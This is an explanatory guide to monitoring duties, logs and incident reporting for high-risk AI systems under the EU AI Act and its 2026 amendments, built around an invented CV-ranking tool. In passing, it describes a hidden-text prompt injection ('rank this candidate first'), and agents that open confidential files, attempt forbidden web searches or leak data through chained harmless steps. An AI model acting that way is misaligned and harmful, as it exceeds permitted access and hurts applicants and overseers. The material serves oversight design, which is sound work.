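# Monitoring AI systems under EU law: unexpected behaviour, logs and audit trails

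## Which monitoring duties apply, to whom and from when

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it covers what companies must do before they release an AI system, but it also requires organisations to monitor certain systems in use, keep automatic records of their operation, correct faults and report serious incidents to the authorities.

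The Act does not define unexpected behaviour, although the EU's legislators count "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the rules should address. Each organisation therefore has to decide what it expects of a system and how it will detect anything else. It first has to know whether the duties apply to it and from when. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the rules that matter for monitoring. It also left two of them with a start date that lawyers can read in two ways.

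### Roles, risk classes and the cycle of duties

Nearly all the monitoring duties fall on two roles, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. In an invented example, a software company (the provider) sells a tool that ranks CVs to a large private employer (the deployer). The employer receives 40,000 applications a year, 48% of them (19,200) from women. With the tool's help, it shortlists 20% of applicants, or 8,000, and rejects the other 32,000. Even a modest fault in the ranking could wrongly keep hundreds of applicants off the shortlist before any of them had reason to complain.

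An organisation's duties depend mainly on the risk class of the system. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes four classes: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties (a chatbot must disclose that it is a machine) and everything else. The Commission once estimated that the last class would make up 85% of all systems. The monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, and Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. A system can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product.

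The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can serve a wide range of tasks. A model becomes part of a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The Act sets extra duties for the most capable models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Act has no separate class for AI agents, and the European Commission applies the existing rules on systems and models to them.

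The duties for a high-risk system form a cycle. The system logs events as it runs, the deployer and provider monitor it, the provider corrects problems and reports serious ones, and the findings feed back into the risk assessment. Nine articles matter most, including the one on models.

| Article | Duty | Place in the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | The provider manages risks throughout the system's life, drawing on monitoring data | Chapter III, Section 2 | 2 Dec 2027 (Annex III); 2 Aug 2028 (Annex I) |
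| 12 | The provider builds the system so that it logs events automatically | Chapter III, Section 2 | Same dates |
| 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | Chapter III, Section 2 | Same dates |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for a minimum period | Chapter III, Section 3 | Same dates |
| 20 | The provider corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls a system that breaks the rules | Chapter III, Section 3 | Same dates |
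| 26 | The deployer follows the instructions, monitors operation, keeps its logs and alerts the provider to risks | Chapter III, Section 3 | Same dates |
| 55 | The provider of a model with systemic risk evaluates it, reduces the risks and reports serious incidents | Chapter V | 2 Aug 2025 |
| 72 | The provider collects and analyses data on the system after release, under a written plan | Chapter IX | Unclear |
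| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents to the national authority | Chapter IX | Unclear |

Until July 2026, the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. But the technical standards were behind schedule, as were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission had proposed tying the new start to the readiness of the standards. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final law set fixed dates instead, which makes it easier for companies to plan.

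### Finding one's own duties and dates

An organisation can work out its position by answering the following questions in order.

1. Is the software an AI system with a link to the EU? An AI system infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The seat of the company hardly matters: as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* puts it, the Act reaches firms that place AI on the EU market and firms whose AI outputs people use within the Union.

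2. Is the organisation a provider or a deployer? The role can change. Under Article 25 a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies the system substantially (in a way that the check before release, the conformity assessment, did not foresee), or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments the original provider must then help the new one, and this includes disclosing known limitations and failure modes. That duty falls away if the original provider had clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one.

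3. Does the organisation provide a general-purpose model with systemic risk? If so, Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, or will apply from 2 August 2027 to models that were on the market before that first date. The European Commission has had power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

4. Does Annex III list the intended purpose, that is, the use for which the provider says the system is meant? If so, the system is normally high-risk and the date is 2 December 2027. Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on the exception must document its assessment before release, and authorities can ask to see it. The exception never covers a system that profiles people.

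5. Does the system belong to a product under Annex I? It is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product, or is itself the product, and if the product law requires an outside body to assess conformity. The date is then 2 August 2028. The amendments narrowed the idea of a safety component. A function that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The provider should also check which half of Annex I names its product law, because the laws in Section B, which now include the one on machinery, follow a separate path.

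6. When did the first unit of this type and model reach the EU market? If that was before the relevant date, a grace period may apply.

7. Who supervises? Usually it is the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems on the market. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, takes over where one corporate group supplies both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it, and where the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. There are exceptions, and an outside customer that deploys such a system stays under national supervision.

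An organisation that answers no to the questions on models, Annex III and Annex I has no monitoring duty under the Act. It may still have to label AI-generated content or tell people they are interacting with a chatbot, and most of those transparency rules have applied since August 2026.

### The unsettled date of Articles 72 and 73

The duties to monitor a system after release and to report serious incidents are in Articles 72 and 73, in Chapter IX of the Act. Article 113 sets a general start date of 2 August 2026, with exceptions. The amended exception for high-risk systems covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III but omits Chapter IX, so on a literal reading Articles 72 and 73 have applied since 2 August 2026. But both articles concern providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Chapter III, Section 1, and does not apply until December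 2027 at the earliest.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, follows the literal wording. It dates both duties to 2 August 2026 for systems in products under Section A of Annex I, and it describes the amendments as having brought that date forward. The amending law was meant to delay obligations, but its drafting history explains the earlier date. The original text, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces, held back "Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation" until 2 August 2027. The phrase "corresponding obligations" was broad enough to cover monitoring and incident reports for products, but the legislators replaced it with a list of sections. For Annex III systems, the literal date is also 2 August 2026, as it was before the amendments.

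Some general statements by law firms fit the literal reading. A&O Shearman treats 2 August 2026 as the start date for every remaining provision that the amendments did not postpone, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* states that obligations the amendments do not address keep their old dates. Neither statement specifically addresses Articles 72 and 73, and A&O Shearman's table of key dates has no entry for them. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu does give 2 August 2026 as the date for that article, but the label may be out of date, since this was also the correct date before the amendments.

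On the rival reading, the two duties do not apply until Article 6 does, because no system is legally high-risk before then. A literalist can reasonably reply that the text of Article 6 is already public, so a provider can tell today whether its system would fall under it. The case for the later date therefore cannot rest on the missing classification alone, and there are other arguments for it.

Part of it comes from Article 72 itself. In the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 72*, the purpose of monitoring is to let the provider evaluate continuous compliance with Chapter III, Section 2. Those requirements do not apply yet, so there is no compliance to evaluate. The monitoring plan must form part of the technical documentation, which is also a postponed requirement. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the plan, three months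 before the Annex III date and thirteen months after the date given by a literal reading. Little of this applies to Article 73, however, because a provider could report a death or a serious injury without any of the postponed rules being in force, and the definition of a serious incident has applied since February 2025.

Two other passages cover both articles, and they seem to me decisive in combination.

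The first passage concerns machinery. The Commission must write equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, a date the legislators chose to match the start of "the relevant high-risk AI system rules". This makes sense only if they thought Articles 72 and 73 would also start for comparable products in August 2028. The other passage is Article 111(2), the grace period. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that reach the market before the Chapter III dates, unless the design later changes significantly. The exemption covers "this Regulation", not merely Chapter III. Every high-risk system on sale today reached the market before those dates, so even if Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August 2026, they cover almost no systems yet.

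Official guidance on when these duties start is limited. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, states directly that providers must report incidents from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. However, a national central bank cannot bind other authorities or the courts. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* suggests the same dates but is not conclusive. It lists enforcement on general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy for August 2026 and puts the "rules for high-risk AI systems" under the later dates, but it does not name Articles 72 and 73. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of incident reporting, but it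 was written when the Annex III rules were due to start that same month.

The later dates are therefore the better basis for planning, but some risk remains that someone will ask a court to apply the literal reading. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) records that market surveillance authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Consumer organisations can also now bring collective actions under the Act. A provider can protect itself with little effort by keeping a register of incidents now and finding out which authority would receive a report. Makers of medical devices face less risk under either reading, because their own product law already requires surveillance after sale and Article 72(4) lets them include the AI elements in it.

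### Systems released before the deadline

Many systems will fall under the grace period, which depends on when the first unit was placed on the market. According to recital 39 of the 2026 amendments, a provider that lawfully places one unit of a type and model on the EU market before the deadline can keep selling units of the same type and model afterwards without added obligations or certification, as long as the design stays unchanged. If the design changes significantly after the deadline, the provider must comply in full, including the conformity assessment.

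This wording suits an infusion pump better than hosted software, which its maker may change every week. The amendments do not define "significant change", but under recital 177 of the original Act it is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". Correcting a typo in a menu would therefore not end the exemption, but a new model that ranks people differently might well do so. A provider that wants to rely on the grace period needs a dated record of the first release and of every change since.

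Providers and deployers of existing high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if those systems are not changed. The EU's own large databases for borders, asylum and criminal records have a separate timetable that runs to the end of 2030. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply to every system, regardless of age.

The European Commission's list of questions on its website still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems, and 31 December 2030 for public authorities. This answer is probably a leftover, because it also appears in a version of the list from before the amendments. The amended Article 111(2) prevails, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* also ties the cut-off to the new application dates.

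### Machinery

A maker of AI-controlled industrial machines has to look outside the AI Act because the amendments moved the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, from Section A to Section B of Annex I. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk systems in products under Section A. For those under Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and the substantive requirements have to come through the product law itself.

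Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act no longer bind the maker of, say, a robot arm whose AI component stops it when a person comes near. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation on the technical design of high-risk systems, quality management, log-keeping, monitoring and incident reports. These must apply by 2 August 2028. The level of protection should end up about the same, but the wording does not exist yet. A manufacturer that bases its monitoring plan on the AI Act today may therefore have to adjust it.

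### Three systems run through the procedure

Suppose the company in the earlier example first sells its CV-ranking tool in January 2028. The tool is an AI system because it infers a ranking from the text of applications, and the employer uses it in the EU. Employment is one of the areas in Annex III, but as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out, the annex covers specified uses rather than every system in a sector. Those uses include filtering applications and evaluating candidates, but would not include booking interview rooms. Because the tool profiles individuals, the company cannot invoke the exception in Article 6(3).

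The tool goes on sale after the relevant date, 2 December 2027, so there is no grace period. From the first sale, the company has the provider's duties in Articles 9, 12, 14, 19, 20, 72 and 73, and the employer has those in Article 26. The monitoring and reporting duties apply by then on either reading of Article 113. If the employer later retrains the tool on its own past hiring decisions, that may be a substantial modification, in which case the employer would also take on the provider's duties.

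The same employer runs a spam filter on its email. This too is an AI system if it has learned from examples which messages to block, but neither annex covers it and it is not a general-purpose model, so the Act requires no logs, monitoring plan or incident reports. The Commission describes such systems as free of obligations, but the employer must still take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with AI. Sending a few genuine job applications to the junk folder would not by itself make the filter high-risk, because its classification depends on its intended purpose. If the employer deliberately used the filter to sort applicants, it would give the filter a high-risk purpose and become its provider.

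Suppose the company had released the CV-ranking tool in June 2027 instead. An employer that buys a licence in 2029 gets a system of the same type and model, so if the design is unchanged, the high-risk duties apply to neither party. If the company replaces the ranking model that autumn, it probably loses the exemption and must put the tool through a conformity assessment. If the tool is intended for public authorities and the buyer is a city council, both sides must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. A significant change before then ends the exemption early. Data protection and anti-discrimination law apply throughout, so a private employer with an exempt system may still have to explain to a court why it rejected an applicant.

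## What counts as unexpected behaviour

From the first sale in January 2028, the company and the employer in the earlier example must both monitor the CV-ranking tool. The AI Act does not specify what they should look for. Its articles and recitals use half a dozen expressions for things that go wrong with an AI system, but none of them is enough for a monitoring team to decide whether an output, or a month of outputs, was unexpected.

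### The Act's vocabulary

The Act's nearest phrase to "unexpected behaviour" is in its rule on human oversight. The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Of these words, the Act defines only "performance". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. Read strictly, "unexpected performance" therefore covers a CV-ranking tool that suddenly ranks applicants better or worse than before. It does not cover a tool that turns out to be able to guess applicants' ages, because that is not part of its purpose. An overseer would have to call that an anomaly, a term the Act does not define.

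The European Commission's *Article 15* uses different terms, requiring high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" that can arise in the system or its surroundings. It deals separately with attacks, such as inputs designed to make the model fail. An applicant who hides the instruction "rank this candidate first" in white text on a white page would be an attacker in this sense. These requirements set out what a provider's system must withstand, but they do not help a deployer recognise an error or tell it from an attack, and the two may look the same at first.

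Article 9 requires providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" when they manage risks. The term mainly concerns what people do with a system. It means use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, a manager who runs current staff through the CV-ranking tool to choose whom to dismiss is misusing it in a way the company could have foreseen, even if the tool works exactly as its makers expected.

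The word "risk" has two meanings in the Act. In the definitions, it is the probability of harm combined with its severity, so every system carries some. The enforcement rules use a narrower meaning, for which the European Commission's *Article 79* refers to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the general law on product surveillance. Under that law, a product presents a risk only if it could cause harm to a degree "beyond that considered reasonable and acceptable" for its purpose and foreseeable use. For AI systems, only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights count. Several duties depend on this narrower meaning, but because it is based on harm, a system can present a risk even when it behaves exactly as its provider predicted.

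The legislators' phrase quoted earlier, "unpredictable model behaviour", comes from recital 37 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), where it appears alongside bias and poor accuracy. A recital explains a law but creates no duties. Behaviour can also be unpredictable without being unexpected. For example, a company may not know which CVs its tool will misjudge but still know quite well how many it will.

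### How the Commission reads "malfunctioning"

The remaining expression matters most in practice, because it helps determine what a provider has to report. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to one of the listed harms, but the Act defines neither word. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, proposes an interpretation. Under the draft, a malfunction is either a function that does not perform as intended or a failure to uphold the performance that the provider stated in the technical documentation. Both kinds of malfunction apply to the intended purpose and to reasonably foreseeable misuse. An incident is an unplanned deviation in the characteristics of performance. The draft then plays down the distinction and treats "malfunctioning" as a matter of emphasis.

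It gives four examples of incidents or malfunctions: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour". It does not define the last of these, which is the phrase monitoring teams most need to understand.

The examples also fit the definition badly. Suppose the technical documentation states that the CV-ranking tool misjudges 3% of applications. A single misjudged application is consistent with that figure, but it is still a misclassification, and misclassifications are on the list of examples. The most sensible way to reconcile the definition and the examples is to count almost any error as an "incident or malfunctioning" and to judge how serious it is by the resulting harm. Other parts of the draft fit this approach. The draft limits reportable infringements of fundamental rights to those that interfere with the rights significantly and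 on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and this example does not depend on what the provider promised in its documentation.

EU law on medical devices defines incidents more fully, and the draft quotes that definition in a footnote without adopting it. The definition covers malfunctions, deteriorating performance, inadequate information from the manufacturer, undesirable side effects, and use errors caused by a device's ergonomics. It is unclear whether a misleading manual could by itself be an incident under the AI Act.

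In October 2025, DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) reported broad industry criticism that many terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, which makes it hard for companies to build compliance and reporting procedures. The law firm says the draft guidance clarifies many of these terms. That is fair for causes and harms, but unexpected behaviour is still mostly as hard to identify, because the draft relies on the word "intended" and someone has to establish what the provider intended. The consultation closed on 7 November 2025, and a final text may word these points differently.

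### Three readings

The meaning of "unexpected" depends on whether an organisation compares a system's behaviour with what the provider documented, what an informed observer would have thought likely, or the level of risk the organisation had accepted.

The Act gives the most support to defining unexpected behaviour as a departure from the specification, because it requires providers to put many of their expectations in writing. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy "which can be expected" and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to include the expected output, the accuracy for specific groups and the "foreseeable unintended outcomes". Two people who disagree about an output can check it against the same document, and so can an inspector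 two years later. But no document covers everything, and a provider that promises little will rarely fall short. Article 15 somewhat limits how little a provider can promise, since it requires a system's accuracy to be appropriate as well as declared.

A test based on what would surprise a competent overseer, someone who knows both the system and the work, is closer to the spirit of Article 14. It can catch problems that nobody foresaw when writing the specification. For example, an experienced recruiter may notice that the tool has ranked three almost identical CVs far apart, although no document mentions such a case. The main weakness is that surprise depends on the overseer. Article 14 itself warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and an overseer who trusts the tool is hard to surprise. Familiarity has a similar effect, because a fault present since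 the first week soon looks normal. It is also hard to prove afterwards what would have surprised a competent overseer.

As a partial remedy, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), suggests in its non-binding guide to human oversight a mode in which the system makes deliberate errors to test whether its users trust it too much. But on the duty to detect unexpected performance, the guide only refers readers to the measures for documenting capabilities and limitations under Article 13, which in practice means going back to the specification.

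The risk-based reading counts only departures that make harm more likely or more severe. It closely follows the law's triggers for action and spares the monitoring team from investigating every oddity. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, for instance, a provider that learns that its system presents a risk must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities. However, a team usually has to investigate a departure to find out whether it raises risk, so it cannot use that criterion to decide whether to investigate. Article 20 also requires a provider to correct any high-risk system that does not conform to the Act, whether or not the fault endangers anyone.

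### Four test cases

The differences become clearer when one applies the readings to cases that a monitoring team might actually meet.

| Case | Departs from the specification? | Surprises a competent overseer? | Raises risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known 3% error rate persists | No | No | No, if the provider's risk assessment justifiably accepted it |
| The system reaches a correct answer by an unforeseen route | Only if the specification covers the route | Yes, if the overseer can see the route | Possibly |
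| The system causes harm within its specification | No | Often not | Yes, relative to the accepted level |
| The system has a new ability that nobody tested for | Only if the specification limits what the system may do | Yes | Unknown before testing |

The persistent error rate is harder to classify than it seems, because a steady total can hide a serious change in whom the errors affect. Suppose the company declares that the tool's recommendation differs from that of trained recruiters for 3% of applications. An employer that receives 40,000 applications a year should then expect about 1,200 errors, and that total is not unexpected on any reading of the term. Women submit 48% of the applications, so about 576 of the errors concern women if they are spread evenly. If 900 of them concern women, the error rate is 4.7% for women and 1.4% for men, while the overall rate is still 3%. This departs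 from the specification only if the company declared the accuracy for each group. Article 13 requires it to do so "when appropriate", which it plainly is for a hiring tool. Declaring an error rate also does not make it lawful, and a rate that was too high at release remains too high even if it is steady.

As an example of the unforeseen route, suppose the tool ranks good engineers highly because their CVs share a page layout that one technical university recommends. Its rankings match the recruiters', so comparing outputs reveals no problem, but its accuracy will fall as soon as more good engineers apply with other layouts. Annex IV requires the provider to document the system's general logic and the relevance of its parameters, so the influence of layout would count as a departure from a thorough specification if someone found it. They might not, because the instructions have to describe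 functions for explaining the output only "where applicable".

Some unexpected ways of reaching an answer are harmless. If the tool had recognised relevant experience under an unfamiliar job title, a note in the file would be enough. But with an AI agent, how it reaches an answer can matter more than the answer itself. If an agent opens a confidential personnel file to estimate a candidate's current salary, a correct estimate does not excuse the access.

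The specification reading does not cover harm that occurs within the specification. Suppose the tool meets every declared figure but gives low scores to people with long career breaks, most of them women who have cared for children. The documentation does not mention career breaks, and overseers who regard a gap as a bad sign will not be surprised by the scores. The risk-based reading includes this case only if it compares the tool with the accepted level of risk, because the tool's behaviour has never changed.

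Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must act if it has reason to consider that using the system "in accordance with the instructions" may result in the system presenting a risk. A monitoring team therefore cannot dismiss a complaint just because the system works as documented.

In the last case, the tool runs on a large language model, and a recruiter who types a question into a comment field discovers that it will estimate an applicant's state of health from the CV. Nobody had tested for this. If the specification lists the permitted functions and excludes all others, the new ability is a departure from it as soon as anyone notices, but a specification that only describes how the tool ranks applicants leaves the question open. The risk is still unknown, which is a good reason to investigate before recruiters start using the ability.

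None of the readings is satisfactory in all four cases, but an organisation can combine them. It can use the specification to detect departures, rely on overseers to find unexpected behaviour that the specification does not cover, and base its response on the risk.

### General-purpose systems and agents

A tool with a single job, such as ranking CVs, is easier to specify than a general-purpose system, which can serve many purposes. A system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If a provider advertises an assistant for "any office task", hardly any task falls outside that purpose, and the description doesn't specify how well the assistant should do each one. But sales material can also disadvantage the provider. If a brochure offers the CV-ranking tool for screening applications in any language, that use becomes part of the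 intended purpose, even if the developers only tested the tool in German.

The same input can also produce different answers on different runs, because a language model usually picks each fragment of text at random from a range of likely ones. A single strange answer may therefore be due to chance or to a fault. Tests before release can easily miss rare harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 runs, a tester who runs it 100 times has a 90% chance of missing it, and even after 1,000 runs the chance is still 37%. An employer that puts 40,000 applications a year through the system should expect about 40 such answers.

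Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy and robustness. For a language model, this can reasonably mean the same quality over many runs, but not the same answer every time. The article leaves much to interpretation. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) note that earlier work had paid little attention to these subjects, and they identify legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk.

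The 2026 amendments prohibit certain systems that generate intimate images of people without consent. According to recital 12, the ban can cover a system that its provider never intended for this use, if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. The reproducibility test applies only to that prohibition, but a monitoring team can use the same idea to deal with variation in a system's outputs. After a strange output, the team can run the same input many times and record how often the behaviour recurs. A rare result may still matter if the harm is severe.

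Providers also cannot list every behaviour in advance. A language model accepts almost any text as input, and its developers often discover what it can do only by testing it after training, whereas the developers of a payroll program can describe each of its functions. An ability missing from a provider's list may be new, or it may have existed unnoticed.

AI agents carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as search engines, email or databases. A team that monitors an agent has to compare whole sequences of actions with the baseline, as well as single actions. *Article 14 at runtime*, a user's post on a European Commission forum, points out that an agent can cause losses or leak data through a series of individually harmless actions. It argues that organisations must therefore be able to show oversight of each action, and that checking the model before release is not enough. This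 is right, but checking each step in isolation will find nothing if every step is harmless. For example, an agent might read an applicant's CV, search for the name online and write a summary for the recruiter. Each step may be permissible, but together they could reveal the applicant's religion to the person who decides on the interview.

Unexpected behaviour is in one respect easier to define for agents than for chatbots, because an organisation can list the databases an agent may open and the people it may message, but nobody can list every sentence a model may write. The organisation can also restrict a general-purpose system to a few tasks in its own setting. It then has to judge the system's behaviour largely against these limits on purpose and actions, whereas it can judge a narrow tool against its declared accuracy.

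### A definition based on a written baseline

For monitoring purposes, behaviour is unexpected if an output, an action or a pattern of either departs from a baseline that the organisation wrote down beforehand. The baseline covers the system's purpose, declared performance, known limits and permitted actions. For the CV-ranking tool, it might contain the following entries.

| Part of the baseline | Entry for the CV-ranking tool | Example of a departure |
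|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ranks applicants for an advertised vacancy, to help recruiters draw up a shortlist | The tool ranks people who have not applied |
| Declared performance | Differs from trained recruiters for 3% of applications overall, and for at most 3.5% of those from women and 3.5% of those from men | The error rate for women reaches 4.7% |
| Known limits | Is unreliable on scanned CVs, and must pass them to a recruiter without a score | The tool scores a scanned CV |
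| Permitted actions | Reads the application and the job advertisement, and returns a score with reasons; may not search the web or contact applicants | The tool sends an applicant an email |

The entries on purpose, performance and limits can come largely from the documents that Article 13 and Annex IV require. Annex IV also requires a description of how the system interacts with other hardware and software, including other AI systems. A provider can extend that description into a list of permitted actions, which the Act does not explicitly require. The employer can add stricter limits.

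The team should set the baseline beforehand, because editing it after a strange result could make any departure disappear. It should therefore date each version, apply it only to later behaviour, and keep the old ones. This matters particularly for a system that continues to learn in use, because a team that keeps resetting the baseline to the system's latest results may never notice a slow decline. An update is not a departure, however, if it follows a plan in the instructions. Article 13 requires these to describe any changes that the provider had determined at the time of the conformity assessment.

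The baseline will still have gaps. For actions, the safest rule is to treat anything missing from the list as a departure. That rule would be unworkable for text produced by a language model, so there the organisation has to rely more on its overseers. A recruiter who notices something strange that the baseline does not cover should report it. The team then investigates and, if necessary, adds an entry to the next version.

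A complaint about harm needs an assessment even if the tool has not departed from the baseline, as the example of career breaks showed. For error rates, the team has to set statistical thresholds above which it stops attributing a difference to chance.

### Record, investigate or act

Many departures only need to be recorded. For example, the tool may be offline for ten minutes, or it may give its reasons in English for a vacancy advertised in German. If the cause is clear, the effect is trivial and no applicant loses an opportunity, it is enough for someone to note the time, the version and what happened. These records can become useful later if they show that similar events keep happening. The team should also count the misjudgements it finds within the declared 3%. They are not departures, but without a count the team cannot know that the rate is still 3%.

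The team should investigate if the cause is unclear, the departure keeps recurring or one group of people bears most of the effect. It should also investigate any plausible complaint of harm, and any untested ability or forbidden action, even if the ability or action had no consequences. For example, women's share of an 8,000-person shortlist might fall from 48% to 41% within a year, a drop of 560 women, while their share of applications stays the same. The cause might be a software update, a difference in the jobs on offer or a fault that has been in the model all along. Besides finding the cause, the investigators need to establish whether the system still conforms to the Act and whether its risk exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable, because legal duties depend on both answers.

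Those duties can begin before the investigation ends. Under Article 20, a provider must act as soon as it considers, or has "reason to consider", that its system does not conform. It must immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and inform the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. This duty applies even if no one has been harmed. If the tool's true error rate for women is 4.7% and the instructions state at most 3.5%, the instructions breach Article 13, which requires them to be correct. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must immediately investigate the causes, together with the employer if the employer reported the problem. It must also inform the market surveillance authority and any outside body that certified the system.

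Beyond routine monitoring, the employer's main duties under Article 26 arise when it has reason to consider that the tool may present a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions. It must then inform the company or the distributor, as well as the authority, without undue delay, and must suspend its use of the tool. Suspension is a drastic step with 40,000 applications a year, so the employer should decide in advance who can order it and how recruiters would work in the meantime. If one of the harms listed in Article 3(49) has already occurred, the rules on serious incidents also apply.

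| Response | Typical situation with the CV-ranking tool | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Ten minutes offline; reasons in the wrong language | Notes the event and the version, and looks for repetition |
| Investigate | Women's share of the shortlist falls without explanation; the tool estimates an applicant's health; the tool attempts a forbidden web search | Looks for the cause, and checks conformity and risk |
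| Act on a legal duty | The company has reason to think that the tool no longer conforms; either party finds that it presents a risk | The company corrects or withdraws the tool and informs those concerned; in case of risk, both inform the authority and the employer suspends use |

An event can move from one row to another within hours. If the web search succeeded and the tool put an applicant's religion into the recruiter's summary, the employer may already have reason to suspend the tool. The tool that marks down career breaks may meet its baseline every month, so the team never records a departure. But once complaints from applicants give the employer reason to think that this tool presents a risk to their right to equal treatment, the employer has to suspend it and inform the authority.

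## Turning the definition into measurable alarms

The baseline for the CV-ranking tool allows an error rate of at most 3.5% for women. Suppose recruiters re-check 200 applications from women in March and disagree with the tool on nine of them, or 4.5%. The tool may have become worse, but a tool with a true error rate of exactly 3.5% would produce nine or more errors about one month in four. The team therefore has to decide in advance what to measure (the metric), how large a departure to attribute to chance (the threshold) and what to do when a result exceeds it (the action).

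The AI Act leaves these choices to the organisation, and practitioners elsewhere also lack guidance. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, quotes practitioners' repeated calls for advice on monitoring methods. For the CV-ranking tool, the employer could derive the following alarms from the baseline. The employer has added the last entry itself.

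| Baseline entry | Metric | Threshold | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks only people who have applied | Rankings without a matching application | One case | Remove the ranking and trace its source |
| Misjudges at most 3.5% of applications from women | Disagreement with recruiters in a random sample | Two standard errors above 3.5% | Draw a larger sample |
| Passes scanned CVs to a recruiter without a score | Scanned CVs with a score | One case | Delete the score and have a recruiter read the CV |
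| May not search the web or contact applicants | Attempts at a forbidden action | One attempt, even a blocked one | Investigate the same day |
| Shortlisting rate for women stays near 20% | Share of women applicants shortlisted each month | Below 17% or above 23% | Compare vacancies, software versions and the rate for men |

One case is enough where the baseline forbids something outright. Rates need a threshold that allows for chance.

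### How far a rate can move by chance

About 1,600 women apply each month, and recruiters normally shortlist 20% of them. The monthly share varies even if nothing is wrong, because different people apply. The standard error measures this variation. For a proportion p among n cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here gives √(0.2 × 0.8/1,600) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point. A common alarm threshold is three standard errors ("three sigma") from the expected value, which here means below 17% or above 23%. By chance alone, the monthly share would fall outside this range about once in 370 months.

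The formula treats applications as independent, which is only roughly true. The rate can fall for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as a month with many vacancies in a crowded field. The team should check how many past months would have fallen outside the band before relying on it.

The band can also miss a large change. In the earlier example, women's share of the shortlist fell from 48% to 41%, a loss of 560 places in a year. Their shortlisting rate fell to 17.1%, just inside the band, so the alarm would have slightly less than a 50% chance of going off in any given month. Comparing women's rate with men's works better. Recruiters still shortlist 8,000 people, so the rate for men rises to 22.7% and the gap is 5.6 points. The standard error of the gap is about 1.4 points, which puts the three-sigma threshold at 4.2, and the gap would have about an 85% chance of exceeding it in the first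 month. The gap also stays near zero when a hiring freeze lowers everyone's chances equally.

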